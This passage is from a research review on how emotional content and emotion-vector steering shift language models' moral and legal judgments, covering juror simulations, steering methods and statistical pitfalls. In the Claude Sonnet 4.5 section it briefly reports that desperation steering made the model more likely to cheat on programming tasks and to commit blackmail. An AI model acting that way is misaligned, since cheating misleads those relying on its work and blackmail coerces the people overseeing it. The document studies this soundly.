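For each of the 20 models, between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same. The average verdict became harsher in 15 models, but usually only slightly. The largest shift in either direction, Qwen3's, was about 4% of the scale. For GPT-5.5, harsher and more lenient changes were almost equally common. The average shifts are given without margins of error, so the smallest may not differ from zero.

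Many verdicts did not change, probably because the evidence in the case file outweighed the statement. Wu compares these verdicts with a finding that human jurors often make up their minds early in a trial and then stick to their first impression. That explanation does not apply to a model that judges the two versions of a case separately, because it has no first impression to stick to. Some of the changed verdicts may be noise, as in the everyday cases.

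### How a plea can backfire

In one case, a woman's partner died of a single stab wound after a late-night argument in her flat. The knife came from her kitchen and has her fingerprints on it. Neighbours heard a fight, but nobody saw the stabbing. In her statement, she calls herself a terrified mother and says she is sorry beyond words. She says he had threatened her for weeks and came at her with a bottle, and that she "reacted".

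Her statement combines an emotional appeal with a legal argument of self-defence and an admission that she stabbed him. Without the statement, a juror might doubt that she did, since her fingerprints would be on her own kitchen knife anyway. Once she admits it, the juror only has to decide whether she was justified. A juror who believes her account may acquit her, but one who doesn't now has a confession. The statement can move the verdict in either direction without the juror feeling or imitating any sympathy.

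The simulated jurors often followed this logic when they explained harsher verdicts. Some treated regret as an admission of guilt. Others said the statement contradicted the evidence or sounded like a performance. In a bribery case, a juror played by Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that the defendant's "charismatic speech" did not outweigh the financial evidence and "his own admission". The same juror had acquitted him when there was no statement.

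This may also explain why remorse seems to help in everyday cases and can hurt in court. Nobody disputes that the narrator bought the puppy, so remorse reveals only the narrator's attitude. In a criminal trial, what the defendant did or intended is often disputed, and an apology is evidence about it.

Wu tried to separate emotion from remorse. The lawyer rated each statement from 1 to 5 for emotional force and for remorse, and a regression estimated how each rating related to the statement's effect on the verdict. More emotional statements led to more lenient verdicts in a modest majority of models. Remorse made verdicts more lenient in a sizeable minority, made no clear difference in half, and made them harsher in Grok and a few GPT models. These results fit poorly with the paper's summary that emotional persuasion can be detrimental. If emotion were the main cause of the harsher verdicts,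 the most emotional statements should have led to the harshest ones in most models. The admissions and weak arguments in the statements are a more likely cause.

The most consistent influence was how well the defendant's background matched the juror's politics. Wu gave each simulated juror a political score from −5 (conservative) to +5 (liberal), scored each defendant by which side would find their background more appealing, and multiplied the two, so that a positive product meant a match. Most models were more lenient after statements by well-matched defendants. But the instructions told each juror that "your role background may affect your decision" and to "especially consider" the defendant's speech. The models were therefore playing an assigned type of person rather than giving their own verdicts.

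As a check on realism, 12 Americans without legal training judged 25 of the cases before and after reading the statement. Their verdicts also became harsher on average (−0.29), with 13% more lenient, 17% harsher and 70% unchanged. More emotional statements made the verdicts more lenient, and more remorseful ones made them harsher. The effect of remorse supports the idea that an apology can work as a confession, but 25 cases is a small sample. Grok-4.3's average effect was −0.31 on the same cases, but +0.31 over all 500.

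A better test would compare the woman's emotional statement with one that keeps the admission and the legal argument but removes the feeling, such as "He had threatened me and came at me with a bottle, and I stabbed him to make him stop." Any difference between the verdicts would then be much easier to attribute to emotion.

### Sympathy for victims, anger at wrongdoers

Sympathy for victims can also extend to judgments of their character. Psychologists have found that people rate somebody as more moral after learning that another person has wronged them. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models for this "virtuous victim" effect. In one story, a student called Lucia lends her iPad to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it, depending on the version. Lucia behaves the same way in both versions, so her character should get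 the same rating.

On a nine-point scale, the broken iPad raised the models' ratings of Lucia by 0.5 points (DeepSeek V3.1) to 1.9 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash). The average increase was about 1.1 points, compared with 0.5 in the human study that the story came from. Each figure is based on about ten answers per version.

The same study's results on sexual assault are much weaker. People rated a victim's character less highly if she had at first consented to intimacy, and Liu reports that the models did not. But only two of the five models, both of them versions of ChatGPT 5, gave usable answers to both versions of the story. Both rated the victim 9 in each version, and because 9 is the maximum, the ratings could hide a preference for one victim over the other. More importantly, these questions concern the victim's character, not the offender's guilt. A court would need evidence that a higher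 opinion of the victim leads to a harsher verdict, which this test does not provide.

Anger at the wrongdoer is more directly connected to punishment. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studied this connection with a game. One player divides 30 points between themselves and another player. An observer with 10 points sees the split and can give up a fixed number of points, from 0 to 9, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The observers were 1,159 adults and 4,068 simulated players, run on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. In the basic version, each observer rated how pleasant or unpleasant and how activated they felt, first after seeing the split and again after deciding whether to do this.

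The models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unfair and less as the price of punishing rose. The models punished a 16–14 split almost as readily as a 20–10 split, and were mostly less sensitive to the price. Punishment was also much more closely associated with unpleasant ratings in o3-mini (a correlation of −0.73) than in people (−0.19), though GPT-3.5's correlation was only −0.10.

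A correlation like this doesn't show that anything resembling anger drove the choice. A model that follows the simple rule "any unequal split is wrong" would report a bad feeling and punish the divider, even if the feeling it reported had no influence on the decision. It is also not surprising that the number of points given up to punish had little effect, because a model has no use for the points.

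Liu and colleagues therefore ran the game again without asking about feelings. Being asked roughly doubled the odds that people would punish. The effect was about the same in o3-mini and larger in the other three models. The paper presents this as the first causal evidence that emotion guides models' moral decisions. The question does have an effect, but asking how a split feels also implies that there is something to be upset about. The model's answer then stays in its input while it decides, as with the anxiety questionnaires. For people, the researchers had a good control, a maths problem answered on the same kind of grid. People punished slightly more after rating their feelings than after the maths (d = 0.19). A useful control for models would be to ask them to rate how unequal the split is. If that increased punishment just as much, the effect would not depend on mentioning feelings.

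### Whether indifference makes a better judge

GPT-4o ignored the general's regret, as a judicial oath requires, but Posner and Saran doubt that this makes it a better judge. Norton and Rapoport quote two of their reasons in *Cyber-U*. The first is that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would lead to a bad outcome, so their apparent weakness "is actually a strength". The second is that GPT-4o decided almost exactly as the students did, so it must be a worse judge than professionals unless students are better judges than professionals.

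The first reason is sound in general but fits this experiment badly. Both generals had done the same things, so if the law was too harsh or too lenient, it was equally so for both. A judge who frees the regretful Croat and convicts the hateful Serb is therefore not correcting an unjust rule. The judges also gave other reasons for their decisions, so a defendant who lost because of his character would have had nothing to appeal against.

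The comparison with students is weaker evidence than it seems, because students may be worse than judges at running a trial or assessing a witness and still be right to ignore a defendant's personality on a point of law. The comparison also assumes that sympathy regularly sways experienced judges, which the larger experiments only weakly support.

Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, describes her own practice in the same article. If the law and the evidence compel a result she dislikes, she writes, "I will hold my nose and do it", although she may urge a higher court to reconsider its approach. She adds that bankruptcy judges have limited room to do what is fair. She therefore allows for moral judgment, but uses it openly and within legal limits.

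According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner also said in his lecture that models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges. He doubted that the reasons a model gives are the real causes of its decisions. The same doubt applies to the judges in the war-crimes case, whose written reasons did not reveal the defendant's influence. Claude's draft of Posner and Saran's summary suggested using AI in cases where emotion might cloud a judge's view, but Posner and Saran added that they were "skeptical that there are many such cases". Posner said that if a case was so close that it could go either way, he would want a human to flip the coin, "so we can argue about it".

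A court may take regret into account at sentencing, so indifference to it would be a fault at that stage. Spamann and colleagues asked their 299 judges for both a verdict and a prison term. Asking a model for both would show whether it can ignore the general's regret when deciding guilt and still give it some weight in the sentence.

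## Emotion changed inside the model

When a prompt describes a general's regret, its words also convey facts, instructions and a point of view. Activation steering changes the model's internal activations and can leave the prompt's words unchanged. Sauter and Schirmer used it on one model's response to suffering, and other groups have used it to induce emotions such as disgust and fear.

### How activation steering works

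A model processes text in layers. At each layer it has a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation, which the next layer then adjusts. Such a list can be treated as a point in space, with each number as one coordinate. Steering relies on the idea that a concept such as fear roughly corresponds to one direction in that space. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect texts that express the emotion, and contrasting texts that are neutral or express other emotions.
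2. Run both sets through the model and average the activations at one layer, separately for each set.
3. Subtract the contrasting average from the emotional one. The difference is the steering vector.
4. While the model works on a new question, add the vector to its activations at that layer.

As a formula:

v = h₊ − h₋

h′ = h + β · v / ‖v‖

Here h₊ and h₋ are the two averages, h is the activation before steering, and h′ is the activation after it. Because v is divided by its length ‖v‖, β alone sets the size of the push, and a negative β reverses its direction. Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands. If fearful texts average (2, 5) and neutral ones (2, 1), then v is (0, 4), with a length of 4. With a β of 3, an activation of (1, 2) becomes (1, 5).

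A large enough push in any direction can disturb a model's answers, so researchers also try random vectors of the same length as the emotion vector. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is very unlikely to lie close to that of any particular emotion, so it causes a similar disturbance without the emotion.

Comparing an emotion vector with random vectors can change the conclusion. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, steered two small Qwen2.5 models while they classified tweets as positive or negative. A vector running from unpleasant to pleasant emotions shifted the answers, but the strongest of 50 random vectors shifted them more. The emotion vector had a larger effect than all 50 only after the researchers removed patterns that are also common in neutral text. They also deleted the part of the activations that lies along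 eight emotion directions. This lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than deleting an equally large random part did, and the larger model's by 1.1 points more. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points in both models and not significant.

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors can't show whether it represents the concept it is named after. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one vector for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and one for utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. Prompting three open models to apply one theory made their answers use that theory more and the other less. The two vectors, however, changed the scores for both theories in the same way, and sometimes produced word-for-word identical answers. Only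 5% to 8% of each vector's squared length was specific to its theory. Most of the rest seemed to represent a general instruction to apply some ethical theory.

Vectors for optimistic and pessimistic tones had much less in common, which is encouraging for research on emotion. But a disgust vector made by comparing disgusted text with neutral text may still mostly represent what all unpleasant text shares. Comparing its effects with those of a sadness vector would help test this.

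### Disgust by prompt and by steering

Tak and colleagues induced emotions in models by prompting and by steering, then gave the models tasks from studies of mood in people. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They also tested a larger Qwen3, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and two versions of Olmo-3-7B. The emotions were anger, fear, sadness, disgust and joy, but each task used only the emotions that human research predicted would have a particular effect.

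The prompts told the model to pretend to be a person experiencing the emotion and to express feelings such as wanting to hide. Words such as "highly" set the strength of the emotion. For steering, the researchers used a public collection of texts labelled by emotion. They derived each vector from a simple classifier trained to tell emotional from neutral texts, instead of subtracting averages. They added the vector at two layers for every token the model wrote, in both its reasoning and its answer.

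The test of moral condemnation follows the human disgust studies closely. It includes all six stories from Wheatley and Haidt's first experiment, plus short cases of cruelty, cheating, impurity and temptation to be dishonest. In one story, a man cooks and eats his dog after a car has killed it. For each case, the model rated its agreement with five statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Condemnation was the average of its ratings for wrongness and punishment, and perceived harm was the average for harm and bad consequences. The fifth statement was that the model would do the same thing itself. Every statement appeared with the answer options in both orders.

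Disgust raised condemnation with both methods, although the difference between the methods varied by model. Larger replications mostly failed to find this effect in people, so the models may have reproduced a well-known claim about people rather than how disgust actually affects them. A model told to act disgusted can use what it has read about disgust. Steering makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because the emotion can appear in the model's written reasoning, which the model then reads as it continues.

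One theory about people holds that disgust makes an act seem more harmful, and therefore more wrong. Qwen3-4B condemned cases more strongly when it rated them as more harmful, both with and without induced disgust. But that correlation compares different cases, so it can't show how disgust changed the judgments. If disgust acted only through perceived harm, a model steered toward disgust would condemn an act no more than an unsteered model that rated it equally harmful. Tak and colleagues mainly describe a general increase in condemnation, which fits a direct effect of disgust better, but they did not test the two explanations against each other.

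A vector that only made the model more likely to agree with statements could produce the same result, because agreeing with any of the first four is the harsher answer. Agreeing with the fifth is the more lenient answer, so responses to it could reveal this effect, but the researchers predicted only how disgust would affect condemnation.

The vector might also have made the model more negative about everything. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) found a direction in each of 14 models that raised evaluations of moral and non-moral items alike. Tak and colleagues report no check for this like Wheatley and Haidt's, and no comparison with random vectors. Their experiment is evidence that an internal pattern associated with disgust can change a moral rating, but it is unknown whether another unpleasant emotion would have done the same.

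Anger made Qwen3-4B recommend harsher punishment in short legal cases, such as one about a salesman who hides a defect in a used car. Under steering, this effect weakened, disappeared or reversed in some models when researchers turned off reasoning. In Shaw and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, reasoning largely protected Qwen3-4B from the influence of an unrelated unpleasant story. A model can use reasoning to discount an irrelevant story, but steering changes the reasoning itself. When Tak and colleagues steered only the reasoning and not the final answer, choices in the gambling tasks shifted about as much as when they steered both.

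### Where the two methods disagree

The two methods agreed on moral condemnation but often differed on other tasks. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B.

| Task and emotion | Finding in people | Emotion by prompt | Emotion by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure sum or gamble, fear | Fewer gambles | Almost no gambles | Fewer gambles, depending on the payoff |
| Coin flip with a possible loss, fear | Losses count for more | Refused every bet | Wanted larger gains before accepting |
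| Known or unknown odds, sadness | Weaker preference for known odds | Slightly stronger preference | Weaker preference |
| Welfare payments, anger | Less generous | No consistent change | More generous |

In the first task, the model might choose between $50 for certain and a 55% chance of $100, which is worth $55 on average. Without an emotion, it nearly always took the option worth more. A prompt describing even mild fear almost entirely stopped it from gambling, while steering reduced gambling gradually as β increased. Tak and colleagues suggest that the prompted model reasons about what a frightened person should do, whereas steering gives the reasoning itself an emotional tone.

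The researchers consider the steered behaviour more human-like but less reliable. This impression may partly come from the strength of the manipulation, since no common scale relates the word "mild" to a value of β. Strength is less likely to explain the results on unknown odds, where the methods had opposite effects. The welfare result suggests that the anger vector contains more than anger, and they suspect that it mixes anger at a person with moral outrage or compassion.

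Strong steering can also damage a model's understanding of the question. Researchers steered Qwen3-8B with a fear vector at the top of the range they used for that model, then asked whether it would prefer $105 tomorrow or $100 today. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it was shaking, repeatedly questioned whether it was supposed to name the worse option, and never settled on what the question was. It then chose the $100. That choice could reflect either fear or confusion, and testing a random vector of the same length would help to distinguish the two.

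An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), found that prompts were the most consistently effective way to induce emotions and personality traits. Vectors gave the clearest control over intensity but needed careful tuning. With either method, success on one kind of test, such as a questionnaire, did not always carry over to behaviour.

### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

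Most steering experiments use small open models. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues studied the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character experiences that emotion. They averaged the model's activations for each emotion, starting at the 50th token of every story, and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the main patterns of variation found in neutral text.

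Each vector here comes from comparing one emotion with others, so it leaves out much of what emotional stories have in common. This makes it more specific than a vector based on a comparison with neutral text.

To test whether a vector made from such stories responds only to emotional words, the researchers wrote messages in which a user mentions taking Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the dose. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose became dangerous, and "calm" became less active. In another version, the user feels great and asks for help getting more. The early layers responded in much the same way to 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg, but in later layers "terrified" was clearly more active for the larger dose. The vectors therefore respond to what a situation means,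 even when nobody in it expresses fear.

Sofroniew and colleagues also examined whose emotion the vectors represent. They used eight messages for which a good reply would have a different tone from the user's, such as one from someone nervous about AI. The emotions active at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those active just before the reply (a correlation of 0.11). They conclude that the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, whether it belongs to the user, a character or the assistant. They found no sign of a mood that stays active throughout a conversation.

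Earlier emotional text can affect how the model processes later words. In one pair of messages, a user writes that their marriage has been "really good" or "really hard" lately, then describes the same anniversary party. Activity in the model's later layers differed between the two messages, even on the identical words about the party. An unrelated sad story would need to have a similar effect to change a moral verdict, but this example doesn't show that it can, because the remark about the marriage is relevant to the party.

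For the steering test, the researchers listed 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data 1,374 and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it 77% of the time after the first change and 15% of the time after the second.

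The researchers tried 35 vectors this way. Those that had been more active for the model's preferred activities before steering also tended to raise scores when added (r = 0.85), a pattern that a general disturbance would not produce. But the researchers added each vector to the words describing an activity, which made that activity seem more or less attractive rather than putting the model in a good or bad mood before an unrelated choice. The model was also choosing between tasks for itself, not judging other people's conduct.

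Steering the model towards desperation also made it more likely to cheat on programming tasks and, in tests of an early unreleased version, to commit blackmail. Steering towards calm made both less likely.

Other researchers have replicated the arrangement of the emotion vectors, but not these causal results. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) used 205,200 new stories and a Gemma model without chat training. As in Claude, the vectors differed mainly in valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion is). The model's ordering correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original study. The result for arousal (how activated or calm the emotion is) depended too much on the analysis for the researchers to count it as replicated. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a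 similar arrangement in Gemma, Mistral and Llama models.

Much of this arrangement already existed in the Gemma model's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the model processes any context. The arrangement therefore partly reflects word meanings, and we can learn little from it about whether emotion affects a decision.

### Good and bad news in small models

In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) looked for the layers that process valence in three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The prompts came in sets of three. In one set, the user has been accepted into a PhD programme, has been rejected, or has received an email about it.

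Venkatesh mainly used activation patching. He or she ran the model on the good or bad news and saved its activations, then ran it on the neutral version and replaced the activations at one layer with the saved ones. Venkatesh ​measured how far this moved the next word towards "congratulations" and similar words, or towards words such as "sorry" and "noted". Patching in activations from good news had the largest effect 53% to 66% of the way through the layers, while those from bad news had the largest effect 14% to 27% of the way through.

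As a control, Venkatesh checked whether good and bad news on the same topic moved the model in opposite directions. They did in 69% to 85% of the sets, so the model was not just reacting to the topic of PhD programmes. But it could still have been reacting to the words "accepted" and "rejected", a problem the Tylenol test avoids. Such a reaction could also explain the early peak for bad news, because an activation in the first layers mostly reflects the word at that position, and replacing it is close to replacing the word. Venkatesh also mentions that words such as "rejected" may be easy to detect.

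Adding a good-news vector made the model's next word more positive after at least 92% of 50 neutral sentences, such as one about borrowing a library book. However, a random vector could also shift the next word in the same direction after most sentences, because it adds the same numbers every time. The paper reports no comparison with random vectors. The bad-news vector gave less consistent results.

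### A choice after the steering has stopped

When a steered model writes gloomy text, it may later respond to that text rather than to a change inside the model. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) separated these two influences in seven open models. They made a valence vector from passages about pleasant states, such as relief, and unpleasant ones, such as dread. Each model then visited two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", and described each six times. The researchers steered the model only during its visits to one zone, then switched the steering off and asked it to choose where to continue.

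With positive steering, a model might describe birdsong in a forest, and with negative steering a terrifying silence. As expected, the models tended to choose the zone they had described more pleasantly. The second design kept the steering from changing the text. The model first wrote all its descriptions without steering. The researchers then had it process the same text again and added the vector only during the passages about one zone. A model stores some results of its computations on earlier tokens in a KV cache and uses them when it processes later tokens, so the steering could affect the choice only through these stored values.

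Positive steering still made the model more likely to choose the zone, and negative steering less likely, in proportion to the dose. The effect was robust in five of the seven models. Berg and Kaiser used several controls:

- Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero.
- Vectors for other contrasts, such as indoor and outdoor, had smaller effects than valence in the five models.
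- When the question asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed. Steering had therefore not just made the name of one zone more likely as an answer.

The researchers then rewrote the visits with a character called Maya making them. In the three models tested, steering during Maya's visits changed the model's own choice 0.99 to 1.08 times as much as steering during its own visits. It also changed the model's predictions about Sam, who had visited neither zone. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the vector mainly makes the zone itself seem good or bad, for anyone who might choose it.

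One model, OLMo-2-32B, also had a tool for removing the steering. It used the tool in about 35% of rounds under strong negative steering, compared with 7% for random vectors and 4% to 5% for positive steering. In one of these rounds, it wrote that it had no personal experiences. Researchers treat avoiding a negative state as one sign of suffering in animals, but Berg and Kaiser do not claim the model felt anything. In this test, the model could read the text it had written under steering, so it may have been reacting to an odd or gloomy reply.

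The effect on choice was almost absent in OLMo-2-32B before chat training. It appeared mainly when developers trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, although the model already had the valence direction. Plausibly, this training teaches the model to connect positive patterns with preferred answers.

None of these studies used the fixed-text method on a moral question, but it would suit one well. A model could process a dull paragraph about legislatures with a disgust vector added, then judge the purchase of a purebred puppy without the vector. This would be closer than any written story to exposing people to a bad smell in the laboratory, because the text would give the model no reason to connect the disgust with the puppy.

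### Whether emotional prompts use the same route

Steering shows that an emotion vector can change a model's answers. An emotional prompt might activate the same vector but change the answer for another reason, such as giving the model new facts or a character to play.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) comes closest to connecting the two. It located directions for valence and arousal in three open models, then tested short negative phrases placed before requests that models often refuse. Every phrase moved the activations towards the unpleasant and calm ends of these directions. The phrase that moved them furthest, by 0.11 for valence and 0.07 for arousal, also increased refusals by 30%. But the phrase could have caused the shift and the extra refusals separately.

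The researchers suggest that emotion vectors work through vocabulary. Words typical of refusals tend to be unpleasant and calm, so moving the activations in that direction makes these words more likely. Similarly, when a model chooses between fixed verdicts, unpleasant text might raise the probability of "It's wrong" without changing how the model weighs the case. This explanation fits Tak and colleagues' moral test less well, because the harshest answer in that test was "Strongly Agree".

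The strength of the steering also matters. Sofroniew and colleagues added vectors half as long as the model's average activation, and Berg and Kaiser steered up to the highest level at which a model still wrote coherently. A story about a smelly drunk may change the activations much less. Researchers could measure how far the story moves the activations along the disgust direction, then steer by the same amount.

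A more direct test would be to give the model the story while deleting the disgust component from its activations, and to delete an equally large random component as a control. If the harsher verdicts disappeared only when the disgust component was deleted, the story must have worked largely through that component.

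## How the effects in people and models compare, and what could explain them

Experiments on people and on models can produce the same result, such as harsher judgments after exposure to something disgusting, even when their designs have little in common. In the table, each person, model, text or case behind a result is one independent unit, regardless of how many answers it gave.

| Experiment | Whose emotion | Relevance to the case | Compared with | Independent units | Direction of effect |
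|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People: hypnotic disgust | Judge | None | Same stories without the trigger word | 45 people, then 63 | Harsher |
| People: bitter drink, replications | Judge | None | Water and a sweet drink | 1,137 people | No harsher than after the sweet drink |
| People: two generals | Defendant | None for guilt | The other general | 299 judges | Slightly harsher on the unrepentant one, not significant |
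| Models: Shaw and colleagues, judging others | Judge | None intended | Neutral stories | 4 models, 10 stories of each kind | Harsher in 3 models |
| Models: Tak and colleagues, steering | Judge | None | Same model without steering | Mainly 1 model | Harsher |
| Models: Coda-Forno and colleagues | Judge | None | Plain facts | 6 models | No more bias than after plain facts |
| Models: Ben-Zion and colleagues | Judge | No case, only a questionnaire | Text about legislatures | 1 model, 5 accounts | Higher anxiety score |
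| Models: Saim and Jiang | Narrator | Debatable | Same case with no emotion named | 7 models, 4,678 cases | Usually milder with pleasant emotions, harsher with unpleasant ones; remorse the reverse |
| Models: Sauter and Schirmer | People affected | Relevant | Same case without the detail | 22 models, 302 dilemmas | More rule-breaking, as in people |
| Models: Posner and Saran | Defendant | None for guilt | The other general | 1 model | None |

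Only the studies by Shaw et al. and Tak et al. prompted a model with an emotion unrelated to the moral question and then asked for a verdict. Most of the models Shaw et al. tested gave harsher verdicts, as did Tak et al.'s main model. These results are closer to those of the early disgust experiments in people than to those of the large replications.

### Why effect sizes cannot be compared directly

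A researcher who asks one model the same question 1,137 times has still tested only one model. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares this to a volunteer who reads 40 sentences in a laboratory, which gives 40 observations but only one participant. Counting each observation as a separate participant is called pseudoreplication, and it makes chance differences look significant. Lin warns that it can make standard errors too small by a factor of three or more.

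A formula by the statistician Kish, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to models, shows how much information repeated answers contain:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers in each group, and ρ measures how alike the answers within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than answers from different groups) to 1 (identical). Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise estimate.

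Ben-Zion and colleagues, for example, ran each of five trauma accounts five times and published the anxiety scores. The military account scored between 75 and 79 every time, and the road accident between 58 and 65. Across all 25 scores, the correlation between scores from the same account (ρ) is about 0.83 and the design effect is about 4.3, so the scores carry about as much information as six independent ones. Running each account 100 times would give 500 scores but hardly any more information. Learning much more about trauma stories in general would require new accounts, and finding out whether the result holds beyond GPT-4 would require testing other models.

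The same problem affects results that look more secure. Shaw and colleagues' statistical analysis treated the moral cases as a sample from a larger set, but did not treat the stories that way. Their significant results therefore show that these ten unpleasant stories had a different effect from these ten neutral ones, but a different set of stories might have a different average effect. Coda-Forno and colleagues allowed for differences between models, but they had only six models, and Lin suggests at least 20 for this kind of analysis. According to *GYROval*, even with 11 to 20 models, a test designed to give false positives 5% of the time can give them 8% to 12% of the time. The graded relation between anxiety scores and bias is therefore less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests.

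Low variation between runs also inflates d. GPT-4's average scores after the military account and the natural disaster differ by 5.8 points, and d is about 3 because the standard deviation within each account was only about 2. If people's scores had a standard deviation of 10, the same gap would give a d of 0.58. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites six studies in which models' answers varied less than people's. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a model gives the same answer every time. The standard deviation is then zero, so d cannot be calculated.

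A large effect in a model is also poor evidence that the effect exists in people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) describes replication projects in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects. Models often showed larger effects than people did, and sometimes showed a significant effect where the original study had found none.

The direction of an effect is safer to compare than its size. Tak and colleagues report their results in a measure similar to d, but they warn that a larger effect in the human direction is not necessarily more human-like. For instance, frightened people gamble less, whereas the model almost stopped gambling when given a fear prompt. Comparing raw scale points avoids the problem with d, but it assumes that a point means the same for people and models. Lin argues that researchers must establish this before comparing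 the two sets of scores.

### Five explanations for a shift

Suppose that a model reads a story whose narrator opens a fridge, finds rotten meat and gags at the "disgusting" smell. It then rates a congressman who takes bribes, and its rating is harsher than it would have been without the story. There are at least five possible explanations, each with its own prediction:

1. Learned association: in the training text, words such as "disgusting" often appear near condemnation, so they make harsh verdicts more likely. The word alone should be enough, even in a spelling lesson.
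2. Inference: the model treats the emotion as evidence about the case or the user. The shift should depend on what the emotion is about.
3. Continuation of a voice: the model answers as the narrator would. Its predictions of what other people would say should not change.
4. A mood-like state: the story changes something inside the model that then affects unrelated judgments. Inducing the same state without a story should have the same effect, and blocking it should remove the effect.
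5. Added text: any passage disturbs the answer. A dull one of the same length should do as much.

More than one explanation can be true of the same model, so a useful test has to measure how much of the shift in judgment each explains.

### Words and what they mean

If a model associates pleasant words with mild verdicts and unpleasant words with harsh ones, its ratings should rise with every pleasant emotion and fall with every unpleasant one. Saim and Jiang found that Qwen-3-8B followed this pattern in 79% of cases, but Gemini-3-Flash did so only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. Remorse is unpleasant but raised ratings, so explaining its effect by association requires a more specific link, such as one between remorse and forgiveness. A model that infers good character from remorse would give similar ratings, so ratings alone cannot distinguish association from inference.

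Other evidence suggests that models can depend too much on surface wording. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models do not react as people do to small wording changes that alter the meaning. According to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), people changed their ratings of moral scenarios after such edits, while models' ratings barely changed.

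Researchers can test the association directly by varying the words and the content separately. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, by Davide Liga, Liuwen Yu and Matteo Magnini, does this for the word "morally". Earlier studies had located parts of models that respond to moral prompts. But a prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" has moral content, asks for a judgment of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally". A part could be responding to any of the three.

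Liga and colleagues wrote pairs of phrases that differ in only a few words. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differ in prudence, such as inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip, or in manners, taste or evidence. A further group described things, such as a harvest, without judging anyone. Five people rated the pairs without knowing which group each belonged to, and the researchers kept the 227 pairs whose ratings sufficiently matched the intended group. They then gave the phrases to 14 open models, once followed by "is morally" and once by "is" alone.

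They looked at attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current one, and at features, which are patterns that a separately trained program called a sparse autoencoder finds in a model's activations.

- In each model, the ten heads that had seemed most moral contributed just as much to judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Their share of the effect on moral pairs was 1.00 times their share on these other pairs with the word "morally", and 0.90 times without it.
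- The features that had seemed moral mostly followed the word. A phrase such as "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated them 70% to 99% as strongly as a moral phrase did. When the researchers removed "morally" from the moral phrases, activity fell to between 1% and 33% of its earlier level.

In a pilot with one small model, the result depended heavily on the choice of control. The average effect of an attention head was 2.25 times as large for moral pairs as for the original controls, which differed from the moral pairs in wording and answer options as well as content. The ratio was 1.03 when the controls were non-moral judgments of conduct with the same wording and answer options as the moral pairs.

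Moral content had some effect of its own. When asked which standard each phrase involved, the models usually named the one that human raters had chosen. Removing the direction that carries this information weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models tested. These results all come from models with at most 14 billion parameters, which completed short phrases rather than answering users.

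The same design would work for emotion. One pair of passages would describe the rotten meat with and without the word "disgusting", and another pair would give a spelling lesson with and without it. If the word changes the model's verdict on the congressman even in the spelling lesson, the model has learned an association. If the rotten meat changes the verdict without any emotion word, such associations cannot be the whole explanation.

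The model uses the same attention heads for every kind of evaluation, so such a test should also include questions about bad manners, ugly murals and poor harvests, much as Wheatley and Haidt asked their volunteers about shopping malls.

### What the emotion is about, and who is speaking

Models often infer facts that a prompt leaves out. In an example Lin cites, a researcher raises a product's price from $5 to $8 to see whether a model would still buy it, and the model may assume that competitors' prices have risen too. An emotional detail can also lead a model to infer facts that the prompt doesn't state.

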